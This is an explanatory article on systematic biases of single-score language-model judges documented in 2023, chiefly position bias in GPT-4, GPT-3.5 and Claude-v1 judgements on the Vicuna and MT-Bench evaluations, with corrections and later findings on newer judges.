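# Biases of single-score language-model judges documented in 2023

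## How GPT-4 came to grade chatbots with a single score

A language-model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to assess the output of a language model, often a different one. The practice spread in the spring of 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4, when several groups began using GPT-4 to grade chatbots' answers. The best-known early judges were single-score judges, in which GPT-4 gave one overall number for an answer, or one overall verdict on a pair of answers, without judging qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately. By the end of the year, researchers had shown that such judges make systematic errors. They favour longer answers and answers in certain positions in the prompt, and their scores cluster on a few values. They may also favour their own text.

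People began using GPT-4 as a grader because the older ways of grading open-ended answers either failed or cost too much. Since the early 2000s, researchers in machine translation and summarisation had scored a text by its overlap with a human-written reference. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, puts more weight on how much of the reference the machine's text covers. Both work tolerably when good outputs resemble one another, but good replies in a conversation don't. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a speaker suggests seeing a movie and the reference reply declines, proposing something active instead. A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is sensible but would get a BLEU score of zero.

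The same researchers compared word-overlap scores with human ratings of chatbot replies. The correlations ran from about 0.12 to 0.36 on Twitter conversations and did not differ reliably from zero on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, while two groups of human raters correlated with each other at about 0.95. For newer chatbots, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reported correlations of −0.883 for a common version of BLEU and −0.799 for one of ROUGE, meaning that more overlap went with lower human ratings. Even on summaries, which ROUGE was designed to score, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reported average correlations with human ratings of 0.17 to 0.21, against 0.51 for a GPT-4 judge that rated one quality at a time.

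Multiple-choice tests can be graded with an answer key, but they did not measure what users cared about. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that a chatbot and the base model it was built from scored nearly the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although people strongly preferred the chatbot.

Human raters were slow and expensive. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *AlpacaFarm* that 1,000 comparisons cost $300 with crowdworkers and $12 with a pool of language-model judges. Human evaluation of one model on their 805 instructions cost $242, which had to be paid again for each new model. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) needed about three minutes per question to compare two answers by hand, or four hours for a set of 80 questions. At roughly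 the US minimum wage, that cost $30 per person, compared with $2 for GPT-4.

### The Vicuna evaluation

On 30 March 2023 LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from UC Berkeley and four other universities, released a chatbot named Vicuna-13B. They made it by training Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), included an evaluation in which GPT-4 wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, rough numerical estimation and coding. Five chatbots answered them. The team then put Vicuna's answer and a rival's into one prompt, had GPT-4 score each out of 10, and added up the scores over the 80 questions.

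The prompt, which Wang and colleagues reprinted, asks for a rating of the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of the two responses, and then for one overall score from 1 to 10 for each assistant. The two scores come first, on their own line, followed by an explanation. Wang and colleagues objected to putting the scores first because a language model produces text from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score cannot have supported it. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let the order of the responses affect the judgement.

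GPT-4 gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, and the headline of the announcement credited it with 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk leading to the words "fun and non-scientific". The caution was warranted, because Vicuna's total seems to have depended on which chatbot's answers were graded beside its own. Vicuna's answers earned 704 points beside those of Alpaca (a weaker chatbot from Stanford), 694 beside those of the raw LLaMA model, 655.5 beside those of Google's Bard and 638 beside ChatGPT's. The highest and lowest totals differ by 66 points, or about 0.8 of a point per question. The scores out of 10 were thus partly comparisons rather than absolute measures, and a percentage that divides one such total by another has no very clear meaning. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. The method still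 spread quickly, and within months Wang and colleagues could describe it as widely adopted.

### Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

To check GPT-4's grades, the LMSYS researchers needed many human judgements, which they collected through Chatbot Arena, a public website they opened in late April 2023. A visitor types a question, two anonymous chatbots answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the chatbots' names. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other. The site collected 4,700 valid votes in its first week and about 30,000 in its first month. The ranking in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) was based on 27,000 votes.

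The Arena uses whatever questions its users ask, while MT-Bench, which the group published in June 2023, uses 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge of science and engineering, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. The researchers based the categories on prompts from the Arena's users, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (LMArena is the project's later name). One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

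For the public ranking, GPT-4 graded each of a chatbot's 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the average was the chatbot's score. GPT-4 itself got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and the raw LLaMA-13B got 2.61. MT-Bench showed the difference that MMLU had missed. A small Vicuna model trained on only 3,000 conversations scored 37.3 on MMLU, hardly above the 35.2 of the LLaMA model it started from, but on MT-Bench it scored 5.95 and the LLaMA model 2.74. Since GPT-4 did the MT-Bench grading, these scores show that it preferred the trained model's answers. Zheng and colleagues described such training as teaching a style that GPT-4 prefers, "or approximately human".

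The models in that first ranking are long obsolete, but researchers still use the question set to test judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used it to audit much newer judges and found position bias ranging from almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro to marked in the small Qwen 3 8B.

### The judging formats

The June 2023 paper also named three ways to prompt a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and gives it a score, which in this paper ranges from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to either kind of prompt when the question has one.

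Cost favours single-answer grading because it needs far fewer judgements than pairwise comparison. The June leaderboard had 28 models, which form 378 possible pairs. With 80 questions per pair, comparing every pair would take about 30,000 judgements of whole conversations, while single-answer grading takes 2,240. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores probably shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

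Reference answers were introduced because GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems when acting as a judge. In one example, a customer buys books for a total of $280, but one chatbot answers $115 and another $295. GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but as a judge it listed the right amounts for each kind of book, wrongly added them up to $295 and declared the second chatbot correct. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers first had GPT-4 solve the problem on its own and then put that solution in the prompt as the reference answer.

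The default prompts for pairwise comparison and single-answer grading list the same factors: "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Both improve on the Vicuna prompt by asking for a short explanation before the verdict, which is one letter for the winner or a tie in the pairwise prompt and one number in the other. Neither prompt specifies how much accuracy should weigh against creativity or asks for a separate mark on each. The reference-guided prompts narrow the list to correctness and helpfulness, again with one output. The pairwise prompt also explicitly warns the judge not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names. The single-answer prompt has only a general request to be objective, with no warning about length.

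The judge combines six qualities into one score. A thin but accurate answer and a rich answer containing a false claim can both get a 7, and a reader can't tell them apart from the score alone. The written explanation may help someone reading a single judgement, but it is lost when 160 scores are averaged. Zheng and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their study, noting that they had combined the several dimensions of helpfulness into a single metric and that a fuller evaluation would separate them.

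### Bias, noise and justified preference

The same paper reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of cases and that it was susceptible to several biases. Both can be true because "bias" here means a systematic error, one that repeats in the same direction.

A judge's score for an answer can be written as *s = q + b + e*, where *q* is the score the answer deserves, *b* is a shift caused by something irrelevant, such as the answer's place in the prompt, and *e* is random error that averages to zero. Averaging over more questions shrinks the random error, but not a shift that affects every question. If the random error is typically one point, averaging over 80 independent questions shrinks it to about 0.11 of a point (one divided by the square root of 80), while a shift of 0.3 of a point on every question stays at 0.3.

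Dubois and colleagues relied on this difference when they built judges to imitate crowdworkers. They flipped 25% of the verdicts at random to mimic human inconsistency. Agreement with people fell, but they called the added noise unbiased because it did not change the underlying preference. They also measured how far one judgement tends to depart from the majority of several others, which was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for GPT-4 with a single prompt. GPT-4 was much more consistent, but that does not make it fair, because a judge with very little *e* can still have a large *b* and make the same mistake nearly every time.

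A verdict that changes when the two answers trade places doesn't establish bias either. At least one of the two verdicts was wrong, but a judge that chose at random between close answers would also produce such reversals. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) therefore distinguishes how often a verdict stays the same after the swap from how far a judge leans towards one position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 17 of 29, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided nearly half the time. Even the GPT-4o-mini result is evidence of bias only if the better answers did not happen to come first, and showing every pair in both orders rules out that possibility.

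A judge's bias toward longer answers or its own answers is hard to distinguish from a preference that quality justifies. Dubois and colleagues showed two answers to a question about the five most common causes of stress. One names five causes in a single sentence, and the other explains each of them and is many times longer. A judge that picks the longer answer may simply be right. Similarly, GPT-4 ranked first on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the grader, but the Arena's human voters, who did not know which model they were reading, also put it first. The problem hardly arises for position, since moving an answer doesn't improve it. To test for length or authorship bias, a researcher has to hold quality constant or measure it independently. Human votes are an imperfect measure of quality, since the crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer answers too.

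Four biases of single-score judges stand out in the work of 2023. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Verbosity bias, which some papers call length or salience bias, is a tendency to favour a longer answer that is no better. Self-preference, also known as self-enhancement or egocentric bias, is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output or that of its model family. In score-scale compression, a judge's scores bunch on a few values, so that answers of different quality tie or nearly tie. Compression favours no particular kind of answer, but it can still be systematic. When most scores land on a middle value, like the 3s that Liu and colleagues noticed on a scale of 1 to 5, the judge consistently scores good answers too low and poor ones too high.

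## Position bias: the same two answers, a different winner

Researchers test for position bias by showing a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-4 as the judge and two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna-13B. Each answer lists seven points, and the lists overlap on greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed because it also covers dress code and language. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred that one as more detailed because it also covers forms of address, eye contact and communication style. Both explanations describe real differences between the answers, so someone who saw only one verdict would have had no reason to doubt it.

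The conflict rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap. Write *v(x, y)* for the verdict when answer *x* comes first, which can be a win for *x*, a win for *y* or a tie. For each pair, let *c* be 1 if *v(x, y)* and *v(y, x)* differ and 0 if they are the same. Over *N* pairs,

*conflict rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N*

A verdict refers to an answer rather than its position, so a judge that picks "the first one" both times has contradicted itself. The consistency rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same. It and the conflict rate add up to 100%, apart from replies too badly formatted to contain a readable verdict. Neither rate shows the direction of the bias, which has to be found by counting how many conflicts favoured the first answer and how many the second.

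### The MT-Bench test

Zheng and colleagues made their main test deliberately hard. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Two such answers are usually about equally good, and even people sometimes can't tell which is better. Three judges, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 (an early Anthropic model), then compared each pair in both orders.

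The researchers also tried three changes to the default prompt. The first renamed the two assistants to test whether the judges were reacting to the position or to the label "Assistant A". The second asked for a score for each answer instead of a winner. The third was a shorter prompt that left out several instructions, including the warning against position bias and the request to explain before deciding. Each cell in the table gives the consistency rate, followed in brackets by the shares of pairs on which the judge favoured the first and the second position.

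| Judge | Default prompt | Assistants renamed | Two scores | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% (30.0 / 5.0) | 66.2% (28.7 / 5.0) | 51.2% (46.2 / 2.5) | 62.5% (35.0 / 2.5) |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% (50.0 / 1.2) | 51.2% (38.8 / 6.2) | 55.0% (33.8 / 11.2) | 38.8% (57.5 / 3.8) |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% (75.0 / 0.0) | 56.2% (11.2 / 28.7) | 20.0% (80.0 / 0.0) | 22.5% (75.0 / 2.5) |

With the default prompt, GPT-4 contradicted itself on 28 of the 80 pairs, favouring the first answer on 24 of them and the second on 4. If it had been choosing at random between answers it could not separate, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 5,000 tries. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 60 pairs and the second on none. These splits show a bias toward the first answer, not just indecision. The judges declared a tie whenever the two answers were identical, so the bias seems to occur only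 when the answers differ, as they did in the etiquette example.

The warning against position bias did little. Without it and the request for an explanation, GPT-4 was consistent on two fewer pairs, Claude-v1 on one fewer and GPT-3.5 on six fewer. Renaming the assistants hardly affected GPT-4, but Claude-v1's consistency more than doubled and its remaining conflicts mostly favoured the second position. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that Claude-v1 had been drawn to the name "Assistant A". Asking for two scores made GPT-3.5 more consistent, but GPT-4's consistency fell to about half. This is a problem for the Vicuna evaluation, in which GPT-4 had graded pairs of answers with two scores.

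Consistency also varied with the kind of question. It was 86% on mathematics and coding, 78% on extraction, 76% on reasoning and 68% on roleplay, but only 44% on science and engineering, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities, where the judge favored whichever answer came first in 60% of pairs. When an answer is either right or wrong, the judge can rely on more than its impression of depth or detail. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong, and Zheng and colleagues noted that the judges' confident verdicts on mathematics and coding were often mistaken.

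The bias nearly disappeared when one model was much better than the other. As the judge, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 73.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-13B. When it compared GPT-3.5 with the raw LLaMA-13B model, which often failed to give a proper answer, it was consistent on 79 of 80 pairs.

Zheng and colleagues did not establish what causes the bias, but they suspected the training data or the models' left-to-right processing of text.

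### The fairness audit of May 2023

Shortly before the MT-Bench paper appeared, Wang and colleagues reported the same weakness in the Vicuna evaluation. They reused its 80 questions and its prompt, and ran every comparison in both orders. Their judges were GPT-4 and ChatGPT (then a version of GPT-3.5).

| Judge | Comparison | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Conflict rate |
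|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B against Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B against Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

When ChatGPT was the judge, the winner depended on the order of the answers. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when its answers came second, but on only 2 when they came first. GPT-4 had a weaker bias, towards the first answer. Someone could therefore have promoted a model by choosing the judge and the order, without changing the answers.

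The conflict rate alone doesn't show whether a judge favors one position. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, swapping the answers changed its verdict on four questions, but Vicuna's win rate was the same in both positions. Those conflicts cancelled out, so they look more like noise than position bias.

ChatGPT's preference for the second answer also differs from the MT-Bench result, in which GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the first. The two studies used different prompts and answers, either of which could explain the discrepancy. The prompt can have a large effect. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to name the better answer instead of scoring both, and its conflict rate on the same questions fell from 82.5% to 50.0%.

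Wang and colleagues then sorted the questions by the difference between the two scores. GPT-4's verdicts were unstable where the scores were at most one point apart and fairly stable where the gap was three points or more. A constant bias would produce this pattern. Suppose answer *x* is better than answer *y* by *D* points, and the judge adds *p* points to whichever answer comes first. Then *x* leads by *D + p* when it comes first and by *D − p* when it comes second, so the winner changes only if *D* is smaller than *p*. A judge that adds one point to the first answer will therefore reverse its verdict on answers half a point apart but never on answers three points apart, although its bias is the same in both cases. A low conflict rate on lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4's when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA, does not prove that a judge is unbiased.

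### Corrections and their costs

The most cautious correction is to run the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Every other result becomes a tie. Zheng and colleagues used this rule when they compared their judges with human voters. It doubles the number of calls to the judge and discards some real differences between answers. Calling a conflict a tie is right if the two answers are equally good, but the verdicts also conflict when one answer is better by less than the advantage of the favoured position. More biased judges lose more verdicts this way. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 and the human voter both named a winner in 1,944 cases, compared with 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude-v1.

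Putting the answers in random order requires only one call per pair. Each model then gets the favoured slot about half the time, so the advantage evens out over many questions. Individual verdicts remain as biased as before, and on a small question set the shuffling adds noise. In the MT-Bench test, it would have settled each of GPT-4's 28 conflicts at random. That alone would typically move a model's total by 2.6 wins (half the square root of 28), or 3.3 percentage points. With 8,000 questions and the same conflict rate, the shift would be about 0.3 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended random order only at a large scale.

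Zheng and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting, adding three worked examples that showed a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, and it favoured the first position in 10.0% of pairs and the second in 12.5%. Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 63.7%. GPT-3.5's rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, but it switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. The longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as before. Zheng and colleagues kept the prompt without examples as their default.

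Training can also make a weak judge more consistent. Before such training, Vicuna-13B was consistent on 15.0% of pairs and gave unreadable verdicts on 22.5%. After Zheng and colleagues trained it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, it was consistent on 65.0%, the same as GPT-4 with the default prompt. This method requires a large set of human votes, and the trained model outputs only a label (the first answer, the second or a tie), without a written explanation.

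Single-answer grading avoids position bias between answers because the judge sees only one. But order can still matter within the grading instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies the effect of rearranging a rubric's scores or criteria.

#### Explaining first and averaging over both orders

Wang and colleagues proposed corrections that keep the two scores and try to make them fairer. They had the judge write its explanation before the scores instead of after, repeated this several times at a temperature of 1, and averaged the results. With three samples, ChatGPT's conflict rate fell from 82.5% to 35.0%.

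Their next step was to collect the same number of scores with the answers swapped. If *k* is the number of samples in each order, the final score of an answer is

*final score = (S₁ + … + S_k + S′₁ + … + S′_k) / 2k*

where each *S* is a score that the answer received in the first position and each *S′* a score it received in the second. The answer with the higher average wins. In the notation used above, averaging a lead of *D + p* with a lead of *D − p* leaves *D*, so the advantage of the slot drops out, provided that it is equally large in both orders. Small differences between the answers survive, which they don't when every conflict becomes a tie.

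To test whether this made the judges agree more with people, three of the researchers independently labelled all 80 pairs of answers from Vicuna and ChatGPT as a win, a tie or a loss. For each method, the table gives accuracy against the majority label and Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. Kappa is *(pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*, where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

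| Method | GPT-4: accuracy | Kappa | Cost | ChatGPT: accuracy | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one order | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 | 44.4% | 0.06 | $0.10 |
| Explanation first, one sample | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 | 52.6% | 0.23 | $0.10 |
| Explanation first, three samples | 58.7% | 0.30 | $3.19 | 53.2% | 0.24 | $0.17 |
| Explanation first, six samples | 60.9% | 0.33 | $6.38 | 55.6% | 0.27 | $0.34 |
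| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 | 58.7% | 0.31 | $0.34 |
| The same, with human labels on 20% of questions | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 | 71.3% | 0.52 | $18.30 |

For comparison, the three annotators matched the key on 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0% of the questions. They averaged 71.7%, with a kappa of 0.54, and cost $30 each. These figures are slightly inflated because each annotator's own labels helped decide the majority.

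ChatGPT with the original prompt did little better than chance. It chose correctly among three outcomes 44.4% of the time, and its kappa of 0.06 implies that chance alone would have produced about 41%. Of the corrections that needed no human help, asking it to explain its judgment first raised accuracy the most, by 8.2 percentage points at no extra cost.

The fairest way to measure what swapping adds is to compare six samples in one order with three in each order, which cost the same. GPT-4 gained 1.6 percentage points, or about one question in 80, and ChatGPT gained 3.1. Both gains are small for such a small test. They also understate the value of swapping, because Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers at random for all the one-order methods and averaged 100 runs. With random order, position bias lowers accuracy somewhat but can't systematically help either model. Someone who always put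 the same model first would have far more to gain from swapping than the table suggests.

#### Human labels on the uncertain cases

The last row of the table shows by far the largest jump. Here the judge keeps most of the work and people take over the questions on which it seems least sure of itself. With three samples in each order, the judge produces six verdicts per question. Wang and colleagues measured how mixed they are by their entropy,

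*entropy = −(p_win log p_win + p_tie log p_tie + p_loss log p_loss)*

where each *p* is the share of the six verdicts with that outcome. Six identical verdicts have an entropy of 0. Three wins and three losses give 0.69, and two of each outcome give 1.10, the maximum (using natural logarithms). Because half of the verdicts come from each order, a question on which position decides the winner gets a high value. The 20% of questions with the highest entropy, 16 out of 80, went to the human annotators.

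The human labels for these 16 questions appear to be the same labels that served as the answer key. Wang and colleagues write that annotators judged the selected questions and the majority decided, which is also how the key was produced, and they describe only one round of labelling. The reported costs also support this reading. Three people spending three minutes on each of 16 questions at $7.50 an hour cost $18, and ChatGPT's reported total of $18.30 is about that sum plus the $0.34 for the judge. (GPT-4's reported total is about a dollar less than the same calculation gives.) If the labels are the same, the 16 answers were correct by definition, and accuracy would have risen whichever questions had gone to the annotators.

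GPT-4 without human help was right on 50 of the 80 questions, so a random 16 questions would contain six of its 30 errors on average. Replacing those six with correct labels would raise accuracy from 62.5% to 70.0%, an automatic gain of 7.5 percentage points. The actual figure was 73.8%, or 59 questions. About two-thirds of the 11.3-point rise would thus have come from adding correct labels at random, and the other third, three questions, from choosing the uncertain ones. The proportions are nearly the same for ChatGPT, where a random choice would be expected to produce 8.25 of the 12.5 points.

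Choosing questions by entropy probably helped. In a separate experiment with ChatGPT as the judge, Wang and colleagues compared it with random selection, and entropy did better. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4, because 16 questions drawn at random would include nine or more of its 30 errors about 8% of the time.

GPT-4 with human help scored 73.8%, slightly above the annotators' average of 71.7%, but by this calculation it was right on 43 (67%) of the 64 questions it decided by itself. The entropy measure missed the 21 errors among these questions and caught nine others. On many of the 21, GPT-4 must have given much the same wrong verdict in both orders, so a swap test cannot find those errors.

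### Position bias in 2025 and 2026

The judges of 2023 are obsolete, but newer ones still show position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, on answers from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. The researchers asked for some verdicts three times with the answers in the same order, to see how much of the inconsistency was random. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's most common verdict accounted for 97% of its repetitions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for 96%. When the answers were swapped, both judges stayed consistent on only 82% of pairs, so chance can't explain most of the reversals.

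The weaker judges in the study were much less consistent. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of the MT-Bench pairs and 23% of the DevBench pairs. Consistency also fell when judges had more answers to compare. When GPT-3.5 had to pick the best of three answers instead of two, its consistency fell from 70% to 34%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 76% to 68%.

Newer small models still often change their verdict when the two answers are swapped. On 1,120 pairs of answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the conflict rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Stronger models are more consistent on average, and *Reliability without Validity* reports a median conflict rate of 9% for 16 judges on MT-Bench. That figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-4's 35% in 2023, because the 2023 test used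 two answers from the same model, and many of the pairs in the newer test were much easier to tell apart.

#### The direction depends on the task

A judge's preference for the first or later answer can vary by benchmark. Later results therefore make it doubtful to describe GPT-4 as a judge that prefers the first answer, as seemed natural in 2023. Shi and colleagues scored this preference on a scale from −1 (always the first answer) to 1 (always the later one). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01 on MT-Bench, almost perfectly balanced, and 0.22 on DevBench.

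*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found a more extreme case. GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts by how easy they are to understand, and student essays by quality. When its verdict changed with the order, it had favoured the first text 97% of the time for school texts and 3% of the time for essays. GPT-4o-mini's preferred position has also differed between studies. It mostly preferred the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but when it judged summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second position in both orders on 273 samples and the first on 27. On the same material, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders on 794 samples and the first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to balance, with 68 samples for the second position and 38 for the first.

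An evaluator can't measure a judge's position preference once and subtract it from all later results, because the judge may favor the opposite position on the next task. Running each pair of answers in both orders doesn't require such an estimate.

#### Close pairs and clear ones

The link between conflicts and the quality gap has held up, although one of the best-known demonstrations is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues measured the gap between two models by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and found that judges were more consistent when the gap was larger. But some of that correlation is built into the measure, because they computed the win rate from the same verdicts and counted every conflict as half a win. A judge whose verdicts conflicted on every pair would give both models a win rate of 50%, and so a gap of zero, even if one model was much better. With no ties, the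 gap can never exceed half the consistency rate, so a gap of 40 points requires a consistency of at least 80%.

Brocai and Becker avoided this by taking the gap from human ratings. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared in pairs and 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 57% and 96%. All six judges were more consistent on the pairs furthest apart in both sets of texts.

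They went on to argue that conflicts on close pairs matter less than a high conflict rate suggests. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking. It gives each item a strength *θ*, and the probability that item *i* beats item *j* is

*P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))*

A reversed verdict lowers the log-likelihood by exactly the difference between the two strengths. If the strengths are nearly equal, the probability is close to one half and either verdict fits the model almost equally well, so a reversal is weak evidence about the ranking. If they are far apart, a reversal fits badly and is a sign of a real mistake.

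The results mostly fit the argument. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of the pairs of school texts and favoured the first text in almost every conflict. Yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, close to the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and 0.56 with overall consistency. With so few cases, the weaker correlation could be chance.

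This is a good reason not to choose a judge by its conflict rate alone, but the order of the answers still matters. Brocai and Becker ran every pair in both orders, so that a reversal amounted to a tie and the preference for a slot cancelled out. Without the swap, a model that always came first would win most of its close comparisons, and a leaderboard of strong models consists largely of close comparisons. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as researchers rank models of nearly equal ability.

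#### Model size and reasoning

The broadest recent evidence on size and reasoning comes from multiple-choice questions rather than comparisons between answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from MMLU and moved the correct option from A to B, C and D. They measured bias as the difference between a model's accuracy at its best position and at its worst, so a model unaffected by position would score close to zero.

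Position bias was strongest in small models. Averaged over four ways of prompting, the difference between positions was 20.7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested, and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. In the worst case, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. But larger models weren't always less biased. Qwen3-235B averaged a difference of 6.6 points, more than the 3.8 of the much smaller Qwen3-32B. The bias also varied by language. With the same prompt, GPT-5.2's difference was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

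Worked examples had mixed effects, as they had in 2023. Five examples raised the difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1.6 to 10.1 points when it had to answer directly. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step before answering, was more reliable. In English, it reduced the difference for six of the eight models, including Qwen3-235B, which went from 12.1 points to 2.7. The difference stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3.2.

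The strongest effect came from models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues describe these models as almost immune to position bias, though they use much more computation. DeepSeek-V3.2 was visibly steadier with its reasoning mode on, both on multiple-choice questions and when finding a fact in one of 20 documents. DeepSeek-V4 was already so steady on the multiple-choice questions without reasoning that reasoning had little room to help.

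It is unclear how far this applies to judging. Reasoning can lead a model to the correct option in a multiple-choice question whatever the order, but two chatbot answers of nearly equal merit have no clear winner, and judges contradict themselves most on such pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the judgements that models gave in the two orders, with and without a chain of thought. Leaving out the chain of thought always reduced the average squared difference between the two judgements, even where it increased the average absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so the judges that didn't write out their reasoning had fewer extreme reversals. Perhaps an explanation commits a judge to one side, as it seemed to in the etiquette example. When judges had to rank a whole list of answers, however, a method with an intermediate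 reasoning step showed the least position bias.

Developers have begun to train judges against position bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a judge both for giving the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict when the answers switch positions. Rewarding both is important because a judge can be consistent and still prefer the wrong answer every time.

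## Verbosity bias: when a longer answer wins without being better

Verbosity bias is the tendency to favour a longer answer that is no better. It is harder to test than position bias because lengthening an answer usually changes its quality. A judge is right to prefer the longer answer if the added words supply a step the reader needs, but should prefer the shorter one if they bury the point.

Suppose the longer of two answers deserves to score *D* points higher, where *D* is negative if the extra words make it worse. Verbosity bias is the *v* points the judge adds for length alone. The longer answer wins if *D + v* is above zero. Because the verdict depends only on this sum, a researcher who wants to measure *v* has to fix or estimate *D* separately.

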